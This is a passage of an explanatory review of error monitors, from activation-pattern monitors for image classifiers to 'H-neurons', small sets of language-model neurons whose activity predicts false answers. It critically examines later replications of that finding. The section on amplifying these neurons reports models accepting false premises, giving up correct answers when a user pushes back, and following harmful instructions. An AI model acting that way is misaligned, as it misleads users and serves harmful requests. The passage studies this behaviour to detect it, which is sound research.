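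Storing patterns only from correctly classified images seems to have been a sensible choice. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested the same choice on a related monitor, which stores the range of activations seen in each class. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of warnings that were right stayed at 68%. Myllyaho and colleagues included misclassified images when they calculated their rates, and acknowledge that this may have made some harmful pairs look normal.

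Cheng and colleagues point out that their monitor, unlike a statistical detector, can guarantee that whenever it gives a warning, no stored pattern for the predicted class lies within the allowed distance. This may help when certifying a system for use in cars, but it guarantees only that the pattern is new. Even at γ = 2, about two-thirds of the new patterns on MNIST came from digits that the network had classified correctly.

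### A linear classifier on a whole layer

On-off patterns omit how strongly each neuron is active. Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, kept this information and trained a linear support vector machine to separate errors from correct predictions. This type of classifier is a linear probe whose weights are set to make the gap between the two groups as wide as possible.

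The detector took as input every activation in the layer before the output, along with the network's output probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. That layer had 2,048 neurons in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and 128 in the classifier for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. Unlike the pattern monitor, the detector had to be trained on examples of errors. Gorbett and Blanchard used four kinds: ordinary mistakes; images from classes the network wasn't trained on; misclassified images with added noise, blur or other damage; and adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

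With all four kinds pooled, the highest reported AUROCs are 0.973 for CIFAR-10, 0.957 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet results come from classifiers given extra training to make them less confident about unfamiliar images. The table shows results for ordinary classifiers and separates out natural errors, which are mistakes on unaltered images from known classes.

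| Dataset | All errors pooled | Natural errors only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.931 | 0.847 |
| ImageNet | 0.941 | 0.898 or 0.868 |

The last entry is uncertain because two column headings in the published ImageNet results appear to be swapped. The abstract implies 0.898, while the printed headings give 0.868. On Tiny ImageNet, the detector did slightly worse on natural errors than output confidence alone, which scored 0.860.

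A pooled AUROC can be high even if a detector is mediocre at finding natural errors, because it averages over all the errors. If 10% of them are natural errors with an AUROC of 0.85 and the rest have an AUROC of 0.99, the pooled AUROC is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The CIFAR-10 classifier made only 475 mistakes on its test images, while most of the other sets of errors contained between 3,500 and 50,000 images. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.97 for every other kind of error.

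The detector learned to separate damaged images that the network misclassified from clean images that it classified correctly, so it could have succeeded just by detecting damage. Gorbett and Blanchard checked this by training detectors to separate errors from damaged images that the network classified correctly. The AUROC was still 0.956 when the errors were also damaged images. This control is useful, but the misclassified images were probably more damaged on average, and a detector could have used that difference.

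Two other experiments tested how closely natural errors resemble the other misclassified images. A detector trained on unfamiliar, damaged and adversarial images, but no natural errors, still detected natural errors with an AUROC of 0.863 on CIFAR-10, so what it had learned partly carried over. But another linear classifier separated natural errors from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of 1.0, even though both groups were misclassified. The detector therefore seems to have learned several warning signs rather than one shared by all errors.

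### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, avoided the pooling problem by training a detector on natural errors alone. Their detector is a small network that takes the last hidden layer of an image classifier as input and predicts whether the classifier is right. Its AUROC was 0.98 on MNIST, 0.86 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.84 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

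An AUROC of 0.84 leaves many mistakes undetected. If the CIFAR-10 detector were set to accept 95% of correct predictions, it would also accept 69% of the errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the detector's accuracy was 92.3%, lower than the 92.9% it would have reached by labelling every prediction correct. Joung and colleagues also found that the predictions the detector marked as wrong tended to have low output confidence, and they suggest that it mainly detects the classifier's uncertainty.

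In the July 2026 preprint *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J claims that mistakes leave a trace in how activations change between layers. The method treats the activations at five points in a CIFAR-10 classifier as signals and splits them into slow and fast variations, which a small network uses to predict errors. The reported AUROC is 79.0% ± 25.3 over three training runs with different random seeds.

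The three runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. Two detectors worked well and one was no better than guessing, so the average of 79% doesn't describe any of them. The 25.3 is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differed. With only three runs, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the average would extend from about 16% to well over 100%, so the average can't be distinguished from guessing. A developer could test each trained detector and discard the failures, but would need labelled errors for the test.

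The effect named in the preprint's title may also contribute little to the good runs. The measured change between layers was only 1.9% larger for errors than for correct predictions. If both groups followed a normal distribution, this measure alone would have an AUROC of about 54%. When Arunan J removed the part of the detector based on the same frequency analysis, the detector's AUROC rose from 90.9% to 95.8% in one of the good runs. The detector scored only 51.9% on a shallower network.

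The newer detector's reported scores may also be too high, because it learned from validation mistakes and was scored on validation mistakes. Output confidence scored 50.5% here, compared with 93.0% for natural errors in Gorbett and Blanchard's CIFAR-10 experiment, which suggests something unusual happened in the comparison. For natural errors, the 2020 detector is therefore better supported than the newer one.

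### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Guérin and colleagues separate two tasks that research on monitoring often treats as one. Out-of-distribution detection means finding inputs that differ from the training data. They use the term out-of-model-scope detection for finding inputs that a particular network gets wrong. Which inputs are out of scope depends on the network, since a better network may correctly classify an image that a worse one gets wrong, even if the image is equally far from both networks' training data.

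A network always misclassifies inputs from a class it has never seen, because none of the available labels is correct. A monitor that counts rare pairs could therefore give useful warnings about ankle boots. Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors in cases like the unfamiliar ape and the ordinary bear from the earlier example.

Guérin and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images but only 80.4% of the same images after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000 of each and flags every brightened image and no ordinary ones, which gives it a perfect AUROC of 1 as a detector of unfamiliar images. The classifier makes about 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the brightened ones. The monitor catches only the 196, or 76% of the errors, and 804 of its 1,000 warnings are false alarms.

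The researchers simulated perfect detectors like this one for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. The sets contained new classes, images with altered brightness, blur or resolution, and adversarial images. Even for new classes, the detectors missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. They missed more on the altered and adversarial images. A real monitor could do better than these perfect detectors, because it might also respond to some mistakes on familiar images.

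Which monitor seems best also depends on the task. Among six monitors, the one that stores ranges of activations caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out in the same way at finding unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, with unfamiliar images included in the test. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of how familiar the input is.

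Even finding unfamiliar inputs may be harder than the figures for ankle boots suggest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that nothing in training makes a classifier learn features that don't help it separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs produced activations much like those of cats, and a standard method that measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training images had an AUROC of only 0.537. Reading more neurons from that layer wouldn't help much if none of them responded differently to cats and dogs.

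Even when a network has learned useful features, developers still have to find them. Li and colleagues improved the same distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the combinations of activations that best detected a particular set of unfamiliar images. But in one network, the combinations that worked best for one set made detection worse on others. *Monitizer* (2024), a software library that compares 19 monitors, also warns that a monitor may work well on one kind of unfamiliar input and poorly on another. Developers who choose neurons for their response to blurred photographs would therefore need to test them separately on new classes and on the network's ordinary mistakes.

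## H-neurons: a few neurons that predict false answers in language models

The monitors for image classifiers use whole layers or thousands of pairs of neurons. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that less than 0.1% of a language model's neurons were enough to predict, with useful accuracy, whether its answer to a factual question was false. They called these hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons. They also tested how increasing or decreasing these neurons' activity changes a model's behavior, and whether the neurons already predict errors before a model is trained to follow instructions.

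### Choosing answers to learn from

The search set described earlier, of questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Gao and colleagues left out questions on which the model replied "I don't know", so the model gave an answer every time in both halves of the set.

Most words in an answer are neither true nor false. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the mistake is in "Sydney", and activations from the earlier words would mostly add noise. Gao and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, mark the words containing the factual claim, and treated the tokens in those words as the answer tokens.

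This means the detector takes more computation than a list of a few neurons suggests. Anyone checking a new answer must first find its answer tokens, and Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) point out in *NeuroActiSep* that this takes extra calls to a language model. The method also gives its warning only after the model has written the answer, although reading activations could allow an earlier warning than output confidence does.

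### Measuring one neuron's contribution

Each layer of the model has one feed-forward network, and the search covers the neurons in these networks. For each token, every neuron multiplies its own list of output weights by its activation, and the network's output is the sum of the resulting lists.

A neuron with a high activation but tiny output weights hardly affects the output. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues used a measure called CETT:

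CETT = ‖*z* × *w*‖ / ‖*h*‖

Here *z* is the neuron's activation, *w* is its list of output weights and *h* is the network's whole output. Double bars around a list mean the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose a network has only two neurons, and its output is a list of two numbers. Neuron A has an activation of 10 and output weights (0.3, 0), so it contributes (3, 0), with length 3. Neuron B has an activation of 2 and output weights (0, 2), so it contributes (0, 4), with length 4. The output is their sum, (3, 4), with length 5. A's CETT is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, and B's is 4/5, or 0.8. B contributes more even though its activation is a fifth of A's.

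Gao and colleagues describe CETT as the fraction of the information flow that comes from one neuron, but this is only roughly right. The two values in the example add up to 1.4 rather than 1. Neurons can also have large CETTs when their contributions mostly cancel out. If A contributed (10, 0) and B contributed (−9, 0), the output would be (1, 0), and the neurons would have CETTs of 10 and 9. CETT also ignores sign, so activations of −2 and 2 give the same value although they push the output in opposite directions.

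CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from research on speeding up models. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) used it for the total error caused by leaving out many weakly contributing neurons at once, and found that leaving out about 70% of them gave a CETT of only 0.2. Gao and colleagues kept the name but applied the measure to one neuron at a time, without leaving any out.

The choice of measure may matter little for detection. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to detect wrong answers to medical questions. In almost every case, probes that used CETT came within 0.003 AUROC of probes that used plain activations. CETT still makes it easier to compare neurons.

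### Training the probe

For each answer, Gao and colleagues averaged a neuron's CETT over the answer tokens, and separately over all the other tokens. Every answer therefore supplied two training examples, which they labelled like this:

| | Answer tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |

The probe had to predict these labels. A neuron that is active whenever the model names a person or place, rightly or wrongly, would help it little, because correct answers have the label 0. A neuron that responds to ordinary sentence structure would not help much either. But the scheme also discourages the probe from using neurons that are active throughout a false answer, including before the mistake, even though such neurons might have given an earlier warning.

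The paper's formula gives the label 1 to *correct* answers, which would mean that the selected neurons predict correct answers. The surrounding text describes the labels as the table does, so the formula is probably a misprint.

The probe is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It multiplies each neuron's CETT by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is false. Suppose only two neurons have nonzero weights, 100 and 50, and the constant is −2. If their CETTs for an answer are 0.03 and 0.01, the sum is 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. If the first neuron's CETT were 0.01 instead, the sum would be −0.5 and the probability would be about 0.38.

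The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest total of two scores: the probe's accuracy on a held-out set, and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. The second score favours neurons that can be suppressed without hurting TriviaQA performance, so choosing for error detection alone might have led to a different penalty strength.

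### Results in six models

Gao and colleagues sampled a single answer to each test question, so the test sets could include questions that a model gets right only some of the time. In that respect, the tests were harder than the training. The researchers then kept equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

They trained the probe only on TriviaQA, then tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of questions. NQ-Open also draws on Wikipedia, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and the last set contains questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the percentage of answers that the probe classified correctly. The figures in brackets are for probes trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

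| Model | Neurons selected per 1,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
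| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three sets of real questions, the selected neurons did better than random ones in every model, by 7 to 20 percentage points. Luck alone would be very unlikely to produce this result, which includes questions that weren't used in the search. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell from 79% on TriviaQA to 69% on NQ-Open and 71% on BioASQ. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) later tested transfer between subjects more broadly, with less encouraging results.

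Even the most accurate probe on TriviaQA, at 83.6% for Gemma-3-27B, would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. For example, if 10% of the model's answers are false, and the probe flags 83.6% of those and 16.4% of the true ones, only about 36% of the flagged answers would be false.

The results for invented things are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons beat random neurons in all models and settings, but in Llama-3.1-8B, H-neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons scored 50.6%. If the test set had equal numbers of acceptable and false answers, a score of 43.1% means that the probe flagged false answers about 14 percentage points less often than acceptable ones. A badly placed threshold alone wouldn't explain this, because a probe that flagged everything or nothing would score 50%. In this model, the signal from TriviaQA seems to have partly reversed.

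Random neurons did surprisingly well in Mistral-7B, at 80.9%, possibly because the acceptable reply to a question about an invented medicine is presumably to say that one doesn't know of it. Such a reply differs greatly from a confident description of the medicine, so almost any set of neurons might separate the two. The 95.9% for Gemma-3-27B could then partly reflect how easy it is to tell an answer from a refusal, although random neurons reached only 58.2% in that model. Detecting refusals would be less useful to a user than telling true answers from false ones, since anyone can see that a model has declined to answer.

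### A small group, not a single neuron

The shares in the table work out to small numbers of neurons. Gemma-3-4B has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, so its share of 0.10 per thousand is about 35 H-neurons. The smallest share, 0.01 per thousand, is one neuron in 100,000. At that share, a model with two million feed-forward neurons would have about 20 H-neurons.

The accuracies are for the weighted sum over the whole group. Gao and colleagues don't report how well any single neuron separates true answers from false ones, so we can't tell from their study whether one H-neuron would be a useful warning. Some of the neurons may be nearly useless alone, like those in the brightness example.

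Cavus and colleagues, who repeated the search with somewhat stricter labels, came closest to a single-neuron result. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, their probe for NQ-Open kept only two neurons and had an AUROC of 0.612. In Gemma-3-4B itself, their probe for TriviaQA kept nine and reached 0.811. The two sets of neurons came from different searches, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding neurons. Still, these results give no reason to expect one neuron to predict false answers well.

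Vankadaru and colleagues scored neurons individually by AUROC, then used the ranking to build groups of different sizes. They concluded that the information was spread across hundreds of neurons.

### Comparisons the study leaves out

Random neurons are the only baseline for detection in the H-neuron study, and a set of 35 random neurons out of 348,160 is a weak one.

The gap between selected and random neurons might shrink quickly as probes use more neurons. When Vankadaru and colleagues varied the number of neurons in their probes, the selected neurons had a clear advantage only below about 50, and by about 300 the random ones did as well. In BioMistral-7B, a medical model, a probe on 500 random neurons from the best layer had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe. A probe on every neuron in the layer had an AUROC of only 0.769, probably because it had too many weights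 to fit with the examples available.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues found much the same with general knowledge. They ranked feed-forward neurons across all layers of three models by how much each neuron's average contribution differed between true and false answers, using activations from just before the model began to answer. They then trained probes on the chosen neurons for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These probes did about as well as probes with the same number of inputs trained on the model's full internal state. Large random sets of neurons were also competitive, and selecting neurons helped mainly when the sets were very small.

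H-neurons may therefore be a compact sample of information available in many places. They can still be useful as an indicator, since a monitor needs only one good sample. But a developer who can read 35 neurons can usually read 500, and the H-neuron study doesn't compare its detector with a larger probe on the same answers.

A more serious omission is output confidence, which a model already computes when it generates an answer. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared token probabilities with measures of how often the words in questions and answers occur in training data. The probabilities were consistently the best single predictor of hallucination on three datasets. If H-neurons are active mainly when a model assigns its answer a low probability, the 83.6% for Gemma-3-27B may reflect little information beyond what those probabilities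 already provide.

Gao and colleagues also don't test a classifier that sees only the question, although Seo and colleagues' results suggest that it could perform competitively. BioASQ and NQ-Open also contain obscure subjects, so neurons that respond to obscurity would pass the transfer tests, and a classifier might pass them too without reading the model's activations.

### Turning the neurons up and down

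To find out what H-neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves their activations unchanged, and 3 triples them.

If a neuron contributes little to the total, multiplying its activation multiplies its CETT by almost the same factor. For example, tripling the activation of a neuron with a CETT of 0.01 changes the length of the output by at most 2%, so the new CETT is between 0.029 and 0.031. The approximation fails for neuron B in the earlier example, where tripling the activation raises the CETT from 0.8 to only 0.97. Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer, so their neurons are normally much closer to the first case.

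The researchers expected the neurons to affect more than factual accuracy. They suspected that a model invents an answer because it is disposed to give users what they ask for, even at the expense of truth. They call this disposition over-compliance, and measured it in four ways:

- Does the model go along with a false premise? One question asks about the feathers of cats.
- Does it repeat false information from a passage in the prompt, such as an invented claim about Marie Curie?
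- Does it abandon a correct answer when the user writes, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- Does it follow harmful instructions?

Compliance generally rose as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. However, some models became less compliant at intermediate factors, and Gemma-3-4B first became more likely to give in to a doubtful user and then less likely. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a model's activations outside their normal range.

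They conclude that H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. Behaviour changed in the same direction on four quite different tests, which is good evidence that the neurons influence behaviour but weaker evidence that what they encode is a tendency to comply.

The study reports no runs in which the researchers scaled random neurons instead of H-neurons. Tripling the activations of any few dozen neurons might impair a model, and an impaired model might miss a false premise or drop a correct answer under pressure. Impairment less naturally explains why switching H-neurons off generally made models less compliant. But it could explain part of the result with misleading passages, where "compliance" means picking the answer that the passage supports. A model that had become worse at reading would also look less compliant on that test.

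Another difficulty is that the researchers removed refusals from the search set, so the model had complied with the request in every example, whether its answer was true or false. The probe therefore never had to distinguish answering from declining to answer. It may have found neurons that are active when the model answers without enough knowledge, which would fit the idea of over-compliance, or neurons that respond to unfamiliar subjects and that the model uses in some other way.

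Vankadaru and colleagues note that the strongest evidence of causation in Gao and colleagues' H-neuron study concerns over-compliance rather than false answers to factual questions. When Vankadaru and colleagues tried to reduce false medical answers by changing related activations, the method did not work reliably. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control, and that it is difficult to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

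If the neurons do track over-compliance, they would be an incomplete indicator of reliability. A model may repeat a popular misconception from its training data without over-complying, and the neurons might then show little activity. They might also be very active when a model guesses and happens to be right. A direct test would compare their activity on learned misconceptions with their activity on invented answers, but the study doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

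### The same neurons before instruction tuning

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model that continues text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to respond to requests. Gao and colleagues wanted to know at which stage H-neurons arise.

The researchers took the probes they had trained on the six instruction-tuned models and applied them to the corresponding base models without retraining. To get comparable answers from a base model, they added "Answer:" after each question and stopped generation at the end of the line. The probes' AUROCs were above 0.5 in all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA in both Mistral models.

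The researchers also measured how much instruction tuning had changed each neuron's weights, and ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). Randomly chosen neurons would average about 0.5. In Mistral-Small, H-neurons averaged about 0.97, so they were among the neurons that tuning changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models, their averages were above 0.58. The difference from other neurons was statistically significant, but an average near 0.58 would be only slightly above 0.5.

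Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons emerge in pre-training. They suggest this happens because a model learns to predict the next token whether or not the text is true, so it learns to produce fluent text even when it lacks the facts. The probes also work on base models, which shows that the information about errors was there before tuning. This is weaker evidence about over-compliance, because a base model hasn't yet learned to treat a prompt as a request, and the study reports no scaling experiments on base models. Neurons that respond to obscure subjects would also survive tuning and give the same result. A comparison with random neurons would have helped here too, but the study compares the AUROCs only with guessing.

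Gao and colleagues used AUROC for the base models because they considered the probe's original threshold unreliable there. Instruction tuning often shifts overall activation levels, so a cutoff that suits the tuned model may flag far too many or too few of the base model's answers. Users of a chat model could face the same problem whenever its developer updates it.

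## Later tests of H-neurons on other domains and models

Gao and colleagues trained their probe on trivia questions, and it also predicted false answers to biomedical ones. Two later preprints tested how far this transfer goes, and their results seem at first to conflict. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, April 2026) found that H-neuron probes became little better than guessing when the kind of question changed. In September, Cavus and colleagues reported that probes transferred between all three of their question sets, even though separate searches on those sets selected mostly different neurons.

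### Six kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi gave each of five open models 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Domain | Task | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question | Free text |
| Law | Identify what a court held | One of five options |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a financial text | One of three labels |
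| Science | Answer a school science question | One of four options |
| Moral reasoning | Make a commonsense moral judgement | One of two labels |
| Code | Decide whether code has a security flaw | One of two labels |

They counted any answer that didn't match the dataset's own as a hallucination. This suits trivia, but a model that calls a sentence about a company "neutral" when the dataset labels it "positive" hasn't invented a fact. The experiment tests whether the neurons indicate errors of many kinds, which is a broader claim than Gao and colleagues made. The broader claim is also more useful to test for anyone who wants a reliability indicator.

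For each model and domain, Vaddi and Vaddi trained an L1 probe on the neurons' contributions. They tested each probe on held-out answers from the same domain and, without retraining, on the other five domains. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
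| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The probes average 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a drop of 0.220. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the probe's discriminative power, but guessing gives 0.5, so the probes lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. The code probes barely worked even on code, but excluding that domain doesn't reduce the drop, since the averages would then be 0.823 and 0.590.

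Probes transferred best between law and science. In Mistral-7B, the law probe had an AUROC of 0.873 on science questions, and the science probe had 0.845 on law questions. The highest AUROC for a single transfer was 0.876, from general knowledge to moral reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, but that test set had only 26 answers.

Some probes did much worse than guessing when tested on another domain. On moral questions, Nemotron-Mini-4B's code probe had an AUROC of 0.210 on 66 test answers, and Phi-3.5-mini's law probe had 0.256 on 192. If about half of the answers in each test set were wrong, these results are roughly four and six standard errors below 0.5, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

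### What a reversed signal might mean

Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another because they take part in several unrelated processes. A simpler possibility is that the probes partly detect *which* answer the model gave.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of the questions in each of two datasets. In the first, 70% of its "yes" answers and 30% of its "no" answers are wrong, and in the second these rates are reversed. A neuron that is active whenever the model answers "yes" and inactive whenever it answers "no" would have an AUROC of 0.7 on the first dataset and 0.3 on the second, without detecting anything about what the model knows.

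This confounding would make the transfer gap look larger, because it raises the AUROC within a domain and can lower it in other domains. Comparing right and wrong answers among only the "yes" answers would remove the confounding, as comparing photographs with the same label did for wolves and huskies. The study does not report this comparison.

Individual entries in the study's tables should also be treated with caution. Llama-3.1-8B's finance probe has an AUROC of 0.890 in the transfer results but 0.662 (95% confidence interval 0.529 to 0.777) in the robustness checks. The study also lists 917,000 neurons for this model, twice the number that its stated 32 layers of 14,336 would contain. The overall average is more reliable, since the cross-validation results for the same 30 combinations of model and domain average 0.80, close to the 0.783 in the transfer results.

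Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the search after telling the models to "think step by step". The average AUROC within a domain rose slightly, to 0.806, but the number of selected neurons changed a lot. For general knowledge, it fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning moves the signal to different neurons. But they trained new probes for the new prompt and don't report how the old ones performed on it, so a user who changes the prompt can't tell from these results whether existing probes would still work.

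### Three sets of factual questions

Cavus and colleagues stayed closer to the original experiment. They looked for H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which Gao and colleagues had also used, and in MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. Their questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and all were factual questions with free-text answers. Like Gao and colleagues, they kept only the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

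The table shows how well probes trained on one set worked on the others in Gemma 3 4B. The first figure is the AUROC, and the figure in brackets is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers accepted. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (71%) | 0.721 (65%) | 0.868 (78%) |
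| NQ-Open | 0.684 (62%) | 0.702 (68%) | 0.809 (54%) |
| BioASQ | 0.626 (50%) | 0.646 (50%) | 0.969 (91%) |

Every transferred probe scored above chance on AUROC, and the average fell by only about 0.10, from 0.827 within a dataset to 0.726 across datasets. The trivia probe did better on the biomedical questions in BioASQ than on trivia, which suggests that right and wrong answers in BioASQ are unusually easy to tell apart. The grading may explain this, because it counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. If some types of biomedical question have long or oddly worded reference answers, the model would fail them every time, and a probe could succeed by detecting the type of question.

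The NQ-Open probe ranked biomedical answers well, with an AUROC of 0.809, but its balanced accuracy at the original threshold was only 54%. The BioASQ probe's balanced accuracy was no better than chance on either of the other sets. In these cases, the probes kept some of their ability to rank answers to new questions, but their original thresholds no longer worked, so a user who relied on their warnings would have gained almost nothing. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures ranking without using a fixed threshold.

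Cavus and colleagues write that their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare different measures: their AUROC's distance from 0.5, and the difference in accuracy between Gao and colleagues' selected and random neurons. When accuracies are compared, the trivia probe in Gemma 3 4B scores lower than the original on TriviaQA (71% against 77%) and NQ-Open (65% against 71%), and higher on BioASQ (78% against 71%).

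An informal replication came closer to the original figure. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a page on a personal project site, describes a search of the same model that selected 38 neurons. The probe's accuracy was 76.5% on 780 answers to questions outside the training set, compared with Gao and colleagues' 76.9% on TriviaQA. A project page has had less scrutiny than even a preprint, but this result and those of Cavus and colleagues together suggest that the original signal was not a fluke of one search.

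### Why the choice of neurons can be arbitrary

A probe can predict errors well even if the search could just as easily have chosen other neurons. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on errors and 0 on correct answers. To add 3 to the probe's score for errors, the weights on A and B can be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5. All three probes make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty, because the weights add up to 3 in each.

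Suppose B's activation on errors is 1.02 in this sample. A weight of 2.94 on B then has the same effect as a weight of 3 on A, but incurs a smaller penalty, so the search keeps B and drops A. In another sample, A might be slightly more active, and the search would select it instead. The two searches would have no neurons in common, but their probes would be equally good.

An L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of the weights. Putting a total weight of 3 on one neuron gives a penalty of 9, while splitting it evenly between two gives only 4.5, so minimizing the penalty keeps both neurons.

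Cavus and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 3 4B:

- Of the 22 neurons selected across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron left out.
- They repeated the search on five random resamples of the training data and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open.
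- They ranked neurons again using an L2 penalty. Only 10% of the TriviaQA neurons were among the same number of top-ranked neurons, along with 25% for BioASQ and none for NQ-Open.

Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar average Jaccard index, 0.467, when they retrained each probe with different random seeds. At that index, two selections of 100 neurons would share about 64. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as confirmation of a genuine signal. The overlap does show that the selection isn't random, but about a third of the neurons changed even though the domain stayed the same.

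In the project page's example, neuron 4288 in layer 20 had the largest weight of the 38 neurons, 1.65 times the next largest. But *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports that the search selected it at only three of nine penalty strengths, and concludes that its prominence is an artifact of the L1 penalty. Random neurons also worked in Vankadaru and colleagues' medical probes, which suggests the same redundancy among neurons.

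Choosing arbitrarily between correlated neurons does no harm while they stay correlated, but it can matter a great deal when the questions change. If neuron A responds to any unfamiliar subject and neuron B only to unfamiliar people, the two may be indistinguishable on trivia about people, but only A will help predict errors about unfamiliar drugs. The original data would give the search no basis for preferring A.

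### Neurons that kept turning up

The TriviaQA and BioASQ searches in Gemma 3 4B had four neurons in common, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open searches had one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three selections. The NQ-Open probe still reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, which shows that a probe can transfer between two datasets even when their searches have no neurons in common.

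Cavus and colleagues also compared the TriviaQA selection in Gemma with the BioASQ selection in MedGemma and found three neurons in common. Choosing ten and eight neurons at random from 348,160 would produce an overlap of about 0.0002 on average, so all of these overlaps are far larger than expected by chance. But random selection is a weak baseline, because a neuron that varies widely between questions may be useful to many probes. A fairer test would measure how often the same neurons turn up in searches for unrelated properties.

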